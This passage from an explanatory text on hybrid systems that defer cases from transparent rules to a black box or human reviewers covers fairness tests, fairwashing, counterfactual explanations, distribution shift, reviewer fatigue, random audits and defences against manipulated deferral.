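4. Older and female: no job.
5. Reference person with no disability: has a job.
6. Bachelor's degree: has a job.
7. Anyone else: use the prediction of AdaBoost.

The rules use age, sex, birthplace and disability. A reader can see their effect by comparing pairs of people who differ in one respect. Everyone in this table is older and has no disability.

| Person | First rule that fits | Prediction |
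|---|---|---|
| Native-born husband of the reference person | 2 | has a job |
| Native-born wife of the reference person | 3 | no job |
| Native-born man who is the reference person | 3 | no job |
| Foreign-born man who is the reference person | 5 | has a job |

The husband and wife get opposite predictions because of their sex, and the two reference persons do because of where they were born. A native-born man's prediction also depends on whether the form lists him or his spouse first, which has little to do with whether he works.

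Ferry and colleagues use this dataset to compare training methods, and the rules do no harm for that purpose. But a lender or benefits office that used them could break discrimination law. The list fails this test if changing a protected trait or an irrelevant entry changes the result. Checking each rule separately is not enough, because the husband's result depends on rule 2 coming before rule 3.

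The list also affects who gets a readable reason. If the reference person's wife is younger and has no degree, she matches none of the six rules, so AdaBoost decides her case, while Rule 2 would decide the case of a husband with the same record. Someone who read only the rules would miss this, so a reader should also write down which people match no rule.

### What the rules leave out

The rules don't show how the black box treats deferred cases. Suppose a lender has 5,000 applicants from each of two groups. Its published rules mention no protected trait, and they approve 80% of the applicants they cover in each group. They cover 4,500 applicants from group A and 3,500 from group B. The black box approves 60% of the deferred applicants from group A and 40% of those from group B. Overall, the lender approves 78% of group A and 68% of group B, even though the rules approve covered applicants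 from both groups at the same rate.

Some of this gap would remain even if the black box approved the same share of deferred applicants from each group. If that share were half, the lender would approve 77% of group A and 71% of group B. The rates differ because the system defers applicants in group B three times as often, and deferred applicants are less likely to be approved.

"Fairwashing" means making an unfair system look fair by giving a misleading account of it. Ferry and colleagues cite a 2019 fairwashing paper that Aïvodji co-wrote among the studies showing that people with bad intentions can manipulate after-the-fact explanations of black boxes. A hybrid's rules are harder to manipulate because they actually decide the covered cases. But an organisation could still show an auditor only the rules when all the unfair decisions fall in the deferred region. It could even deliberately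 choose rules that cover the uncontroversial cases.

Two tests can check the whole system for bias using only its predictions. The first is to change one trait in each record, such as sex, rerun the system, and count how often the result or the route changes. This cannot detect a black box that uses a substitute for the trait, such as a postcode. The second is to compare approval rates by group, separately for people the transparent model decides on and people it defers. This detects the effect of substitutes, but a difference in rates does not show whether the decisions are unfair, so someone has to investigate the reason.

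A more readable fallback would also reduce the problem. Heile and colleagues tried an Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up one curve for each feature and a limited number of terms for pairs of features. People can inspect each curve, although the full model may be too large to follow. The Explainable Boosting Machine was nearly as accurate as XGBoost on some datasets but clearly less accurate on others, especially Bike and Phishing.

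### Explaining why a case was deferred

A person whose case is deferred can also ask what would have to be different for the system to decide it with a readable rule. Such an answer is usually called a counterfactual explanation.

In the COMPAS rule list, the 22-year-old man with two prior crimes would match a rule if he were 30 or over. The 45-year-old woman with ten prior crimes would match the rule that predicts no reoffending if she had three prior crimes, or the rule that predicts reoffending if she were 28. Telling a reviewer that her case combines a feature of each rule is more useful than saying only that no rule matched.

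For rules and trees, software can find the exact smallest change to a case that would alter whether it is deferred. The distance measure that Heile and colleagues use to weight training cases already finds the smallest change that would make the trees defer a covered case, and the same calculation in the other direction gives the smallest change that would bring a deferred case into the covered region. For a scorecard with a deferral band, the answer is the number of points to either edge of the band. If the deferral rule is a neural network, software has to search by changing the record and rerunning the network, and the result describes only that person's case.

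Counterfactual explanations also help to test the deferral rule. The organisation can generate one for each deferred case in the held-out data and look for three kinds of failure:

- The explanation is wrong. After making the change and running the system again, the case is still deferred. This can happen when the explanation comes from a simplified copy of the deferral rule instead of the rule itself.
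- The change is trivial. If an applicant with an income of $30,001 goes to the black box and one with $29,999 gets a readable rule, the cut-off needs a justification or a wider margin.
- Many cases have the same explanation. If 400 of 2,000 deferred applications would have matched a rule had the income field not been blank, the lender should correct its form before it retrains any model.

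## Keeping the deferral rule reliable in use

Tests before release measure how well a deferral rule performs on cases like those in the test data. Once the system is in use, the rule stays fixed while the cases, the reviewers and the black box change, so the organisation has to keep measuring the rule's performance. This is hardest in the covered region, where nobody else checks the transparent model's decisions.

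### Unfamiliar cases that match a familiar rule

A rule checks only the features in its conditions, so it decides every case that meets them, however unusual the case is in other ways. A rule that approves applicants with no missed payments will also approve a newcomer to the country who has none because she has never had a loan.

Distribution shift, a difference between the training cases and the cases the system receives in use, can therefore raise selective risk without changing coverage. In the loan tree from the previous section, seasonal workers made up a tenth of one leaf, and 40% of them defaulted, compared with about 1% of everyone else in the leaf. If their share grows to 30%, the leaf's error rate rises from 5% to 12.8% (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 1.1%). The leaf's confidence stays at 95% because it is calculated from the training cases, so the tree still decides all of these cases and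 coverage stays the same.

A lender that monitors only its deferral rate would not notice the change. It could detect the change by comparing the mix of applicants in each leaf with the mix in the training data, using every recorded feature, not just those in the tree. This comparison doesn't require loan outcomes, but it works only if the application form asks about seasonal work.

Experiments on neural networks show that confidence can fail badly under shift. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares models with an ideal that defers all its wrong answers before any right ones. An ideal model that is right on 80% of cases could decide those cases without an error. If it deferred a random fifth instead, it would still be wrong on 20% of the rest. The tests included an increasingly distorted artificial dataset and a cancer detector applied to images from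 a hospital system outside its training data. As the shift grew, the models fell further below the ideal and became "over-confidently wrong". *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a longer work that repeats the analysis, also tests photographs corrupted at five levels of severity and reports the same trend.

Recalibration does not solve this problem. In the first of these works, a standard correction called temperature scaling brought confidence much closer to actual accuracy, but it did not close the gap to the ideal because it barely changes how cases rank by confidence.

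Another defence is to defer cases that look unlike the training data, even when the model is confident about them. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) tests this on flow cytometry, which measures individual cells in a sample. The test subjects came from two groups that differed from the training data, one in time and the other in the panel of markers. Rejecting the 30.9% of subjects whose data differed most from the training set reduced the classifier's error rate on the remaining cases from 19% to 13%, but the classifier was right on 67% of the rejected subjects.

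An organisation can estimate its error rate in a new place before any outcomes arrive there. Suppose a lender's rules are wrong on 3% of employees and 10% of self-employed people. The self-employed are 20% of its past applicants but half of the applicants in a city where it plans to open, so the expected error rate there is 6.5%. The error rate in the lender's own records would be lower, because it knows the outcome only for people it lent to. If it approved 90% of employees and 30% of the self-employed, that rate would be about 3.5%.

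Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both problems at once. On records from the eICU hospital database, their estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that corrected for only one. Their correction assumes that past decisions about whose outcome to observe depended only on recorded features, so it fails if, for example, loan officers refused people because of an impression they never wrote down.

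A certified threshold must be certified again after a shift, and sometimes no threshold will qualify. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) tests for a limit on selective risk and a minimum coverage together, while allowing for a change in the inputs. On a real workload, 15 of the 64 candidate settings passed the coverage test but none passed the risk test, and all 11 variants of the method refused a certificate. A refusal means only that the data don't support the guarantee, and the system may still be safe. The organisation then has to collect more data, accept a weaker guarantee or send more cases to the fallback.

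### When the fallback changes

The right threshold also depends on the fallback's error rate, which can change while the cases stay the same. In the 10,000-case example, deferring the "medium" confidence band pays because the transparent model is wrong on 14% of its cases, the reviewers are wrong on 10%, and a review costs only 0.02 of an error. Changes in the fallback can move the threshold in either direction:

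- If the reviewers' error rate in the medium band rises above 12%, the transparent model should keep that band, and coverage should rise from 65% to 80%.
- If a better fallback cuts its error rate in the "high" band from 5% to 3%, deferring that band costs 75 + 50 = 125, against 150 for keeping it. Coverage should fall to 40%.

People's accuracy can change by this much within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also analysed a dataset in which 2,571 people each labelled 200 photographs. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of the session to the second for 18 people (0.7%), nine of whom had passed the dataset's attention checks. Such large declines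 were rare, but the task was short and easy.

Reviewers also leave, and their replacements have no track record. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) models what the experts have in common as well as how they differ, so one expert's answer updates the estimates for all the others, including those who are away. When an expert leaves, returns or joins, the others need no refitting, but a newcomer needs starting estimates. Sharing information helps when reviewers' errors rise and fall together, for example because a new form confuses everyone. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers both human and automated experts, and its hardest tests let an expert's accuracy drift between perfect and random guessing while availability changes.

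A supplier's update to a black box can lower its average error rate and still make a hybrid less accurate. In the lender's example from the first section, the black box was wrong on 5% of 600 routine applications and 30% of 400 difficult ones, or 150 in total. Suppose a new version is wrong on 2% of the routine applications and 32% of the difficult ones, or 12 + 128 = 140 in total. But the hybrid sends it only the difficult applications, so the hybrid's errors rise from 156 to 164. The lender would now make 24 fewer errors by using the black box for everything, because the new version is much better than the scorecard on routine applications.

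The lender can find this out by keeping a set of past cases with known outcomes, both covered and deferred, and running each new version on them before switching to it. Rules selected in training to correct the old version's mistakes need the same check, since the new version may not make those mistakes.

### Deferral rules that follow a reviewer's accuracy

For a reviewer whose accuracy changes, the best deferral rule is the usual comparison with time added:

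defer if P(person is right at time t | x) ≥ P(model is right | x)

Tracking changes in a person's accuracy over time matters only when that accuracy crosses the model's. Suppose the model is right on 88% of a certain type of X-ray. It should defer those X-rays to a radiologist who is right on 95% of them in the morning, and keep them once she falls to 80% in the afternoon. If she stays above 88% all day, tracking her accuracy would not change which X-rays the model defers.

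Mou and colleagues train this rule with the softmax loss described earlier, summed over the positions in a working session. One version has a separate deferral score for each position, so it can learn that a person usually does worse on the fortieth image than on the tenth. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next. Its inputs include whether the person's last checked answer was right. This is available only for deferred cases, so the system keeps the last known result between deferrals.

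The first test used CIFAR-10 photographs and simulated reviewers, whose accuracy over 50 images followed that of three real annotators. The figures below are the percentages of images the whole system classified correctly.

| Annotator's accuracy during the session | Ordinary learning to defer | Separate score for each position | Recurrent network | Recurrent network without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
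| Nearly perfect, then collapses | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| Drops briefly, then recovers | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Improves, stays high, then declines | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

When Mou and colleagues replayed the real answers of three annotators, the recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last gain could be chance. The largest gain came from the first annotator, who passed only six of ten attention checks and probably stopped trying. The smaller gains for the other two are a better guide to what to expect with conscientious staff.

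Most of the gain came from learning in advance how the simulated reviewer's accuracy changes over a session. The reviewer followed the same curve in training and testing, so the system could predict from the position in the session when accuracy would fall. Feedback on the reviewer's answers added at most 0.36 points in this case, and up to 0.58 points when accuracy dropped unexpectedly for five images.

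Real reviewers tire at different points on different days. In one test, Mou and colleagues continued the sessions for ten images beyond the trained length and made the third annotator 10 points less accurate. The recurrent network then did 1.6 points worse than ordinary learning to defer. The version with separate scores, which reused its last score for the extra images, stayed slightly ahead of ordinary learning to defer.

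Mou and colleagues also tested the method on chest X-rays, where the average AUC rose from 0.792 to about 0.837. They based the simulated radiologist's pattern on a study of how residents' reports changed over the working week, but enlarged the swings until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. This stress test, as they call it, shows that the method can follow a strong drift, but not how much a hospital would gain.

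Accuracy may also depend on how many cases a person has reviewed rather than on the time of day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates people whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls as they tire, with fatigue depending only on the cases they receive. Each deferral therefore makes later reviews slightly less accurate. If one review adds 0.01 percentage points to the error rate of the next 100 reviews, it causes an extra 0.01 errors on average. A review that was counted as equivalent to 0.02 errors should then count as 0.03. The last review of the day still counts as 0.02, because no reviews follow it.

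Using a recurrent network to choose which cases to defer would make a hybrid's deferral rule unreadable. A lender could instead publish two thresholds, one for the first 50 cases a reviewer handles each day and another for the rest. However, the model could still decide one applicant's case and send another with an identical record to a reviewer, depending on the time of day. Capping each reviewer's daily cases and holding any others until the next day avoids this but delays some decisions.

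### Random audits of covered cases

Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when a tired expert has recovered, and suggest deferring occasionally to gather feedback. Errors in the covered region are similarly hard to detect. Reviewers may notice something odd about the cases they receive, but they never see the covered ones, and people who received wrong decisions may not complain, especially if the mistake was in their favour.

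The remedy is to have a person review a random sample of covered cases every month. In the 10,000-case example, auditing 200 of the 6,500 covered cases would add about 6% to the 3,500 reviews staff already do. The auditor should judge each case before seeing the transparent model's answer, because Bondi and colleagues found that people tend to follow a prediction they can see.

At a selective risk of 3.5%, the 200 audited cases contain 7 errors on average. If the risk doubles to 7%, they contain 14 on average. Both counts vary by chance, with standard deviations of about 2.6 and 3.6, so the organisation has to choose how many errors will trigger an investigation. For each choice, the binomial distribution gives the probability of investigating when the risk is still 3.5% and the probability of missing a rise to 7%, assuming that the auditors recognise every error.

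| Errors that trigger the alarm | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Alarm in the first month after the risk doubles | Alarm within three months of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 17% | 89% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 12 or more | 5% | 46% | 75% | 98% |
| 14 or more | 1% | 13% | 54% | 90% |
| 16 or more | 0.2% | 2% | 33% | 70% |

An alarm set at 14, the average after the risk has doubled, misses the doubling in the first month nearly half the time. An alarm at 12 is a reasonable choice if a false alarm takes only a few days to check. Smaller increases are harder to detect. If the risk rises by half, to 5.25%, an alarm at 12 goes off in only about 36% of months.

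Adding up the audits over a quarter detects a rise in risk more reliably from the same data. With 600 cases and an alarm at 30 errors, the chance of a false alarm in a year is about 13%, the same as for the monthly alarm at 14 errors. The chance of detecting a doubled risk within three months rises from 90% to about 98%. However, the transparent model would have made about 680 extra errors by the end of the quarter, so an organisation may want to run a monthly alarm as well.

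A random sample contains few cases from rules that are seldom used. For example, a rule that decides 2% of the covered cases would get about four of the 200 audits each month. The organisation can instead audit a fixed number of cases per rule and weight the results by each rule's share of the covered cases. It then has to recalculate the alarm levels.

Some outcomes take years to appear, and a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Audits of loan decisions therefore measure how often the auditor disagrees with the rules. A rising rate of disagreement is still a warning, although the auditor's judgment may be what has changed. Auditing some of last year's cases again alongside the new ones helps to show whether it has.

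When an alarm goes off, a transparent model makes the cause easier to find. If eight of the 12 errors come from one rule, the organisation can defer that rule's cases the same day and leave the other rules in place. It then needs enough reviewers for the extra cases.

### Comparing cases just either side of the threshold

Audits show how often the transparent model is wrong, but an organisation also needs to know whether its deferral threshold is set correctly. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) address this in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* by examining the causal effect of deferring a case on the accuracy of the decision.

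If the model's answers on deferred cases are available, as they usually are in a hybrid, this is the same comparison as in the tests before release. Palomba and colleagues made it separately for men and women, using chest X-rays. Deferral improved accuracy for men by up to 26 percentage points. The improvement for women was smaller and could have been chance. The paper concludes that deferral helps male patients but not female ones, but the data don't rule out a real benefit for women.

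Sometimes only the decision that the system actually used is available, for example because an operator won't share the model's answers on deferred cases. Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, which relies on the similarity of cases just either side of a cut-off:

1. Sort the cases by the score that decides whether the system defers them.
2. Among deferred cases close to the threshold, fit a line that predicts the reviewers' accuracy from the score.
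3. Do the same for the model's accuracy on the cases it kept close to the threshold.
4. Extend both lines to the threshold and subtract the model's accuracy from the reviewers'.

The system should defer more cases if the difference is larger than the cost of a review, and fewer if it is smaller. On artificial data, the estimated difference was −36 points when the model decided 20% of cases and +49 points when it decided 60%. It was close to zero when the model decided 40% to 50%, the range in which the whole system was most accurate.

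On four real datasets, most of the estimates could not be distinguished from zero. Palomba and colleagues suggest that the test sets were small and that people and models performed about equally well near the threshold. A rough calculation shows that the method needs many cases. Suppose reviewers are right on 93% of 400 cases on one side of the threshold and the model is right on 90% of 400 cases on the other. The difference is 3 points, with a standard error of about 2 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from −1 to 7 points.

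The method assumes that the accuracy of both the reviewers and the model changes smoothly around the threshold. If applicants adjust their stated income to land on one side of it, the groups just above and below are no longer alike. The method suits scorecards with many possible totals better than small trees, which may have no cases just either side of the threshold. The result applies only near the threshold, so random audits are still necessary to check cases far from it, such as the seasonal workers in a leaf with 95% confidence.

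### Deliberate misuse

People outside the organisation may try to change where cases go. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) study small changes to an input that alter which model or person receives it. Such changes can overload a decision-maker, send cases to an unsuitable one, or steer them towards a chosen recipient, such as a specialist who earns a fee per case and shares it with the attacker. Their proposed defence, SARD, trains the deferral rule against the most harmful change within a set distance of each training case.

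Anyone can see the cut-offs in a readable deferral rule, so an applicant can work out which entry to change. The organisation can also see which few entries matter and verify those. Even without knowing any outcomes, it can look for applications piling up just to one side of a cut-off, which is a warning sign.

An operator can also misuse deferral to withhold service from certain people. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, show that an institution can artificially lower a model's confidence for a chosen group while its predictions for them stay correct. The institution can then send these people to a slow or demanding review without ever refusing them. In a test on credit records, the group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted home-improvement loans, about 2% of the data. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and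 91.8% after, so an audit of overall accuracy would not detect it.

Rabanser and colleagues propose a defence that checks calibration instead. The model has low confidence in its answers for the chosen group, but those answers are mostly right. On the credit data, this mismatch raised the average calibration error only from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but the error was 11 points in the confidence band that contained the group. The check therefore tests each band separately. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets an auditor verify that the figures come from the institution's actual model without seeing the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per credit record but about five and a half minutes per photograph for a large image network.

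The check can miss the manipulation if the auditor's data contain too few people from the affected group. Models can also be badly calibrated for innocent reasons, so a failed check justifies an investigation but does not prove misconduct.

These experiments used only neural networks. If the rules were published, a reader could see a condition that deferred young people with low credit scores. The operator could still treat people badly after deferring them, and neither the rules nor the coverage figures would show it. An auditor should therefore also ask how long deferred people in each group wait and how many give up before they get a decision.
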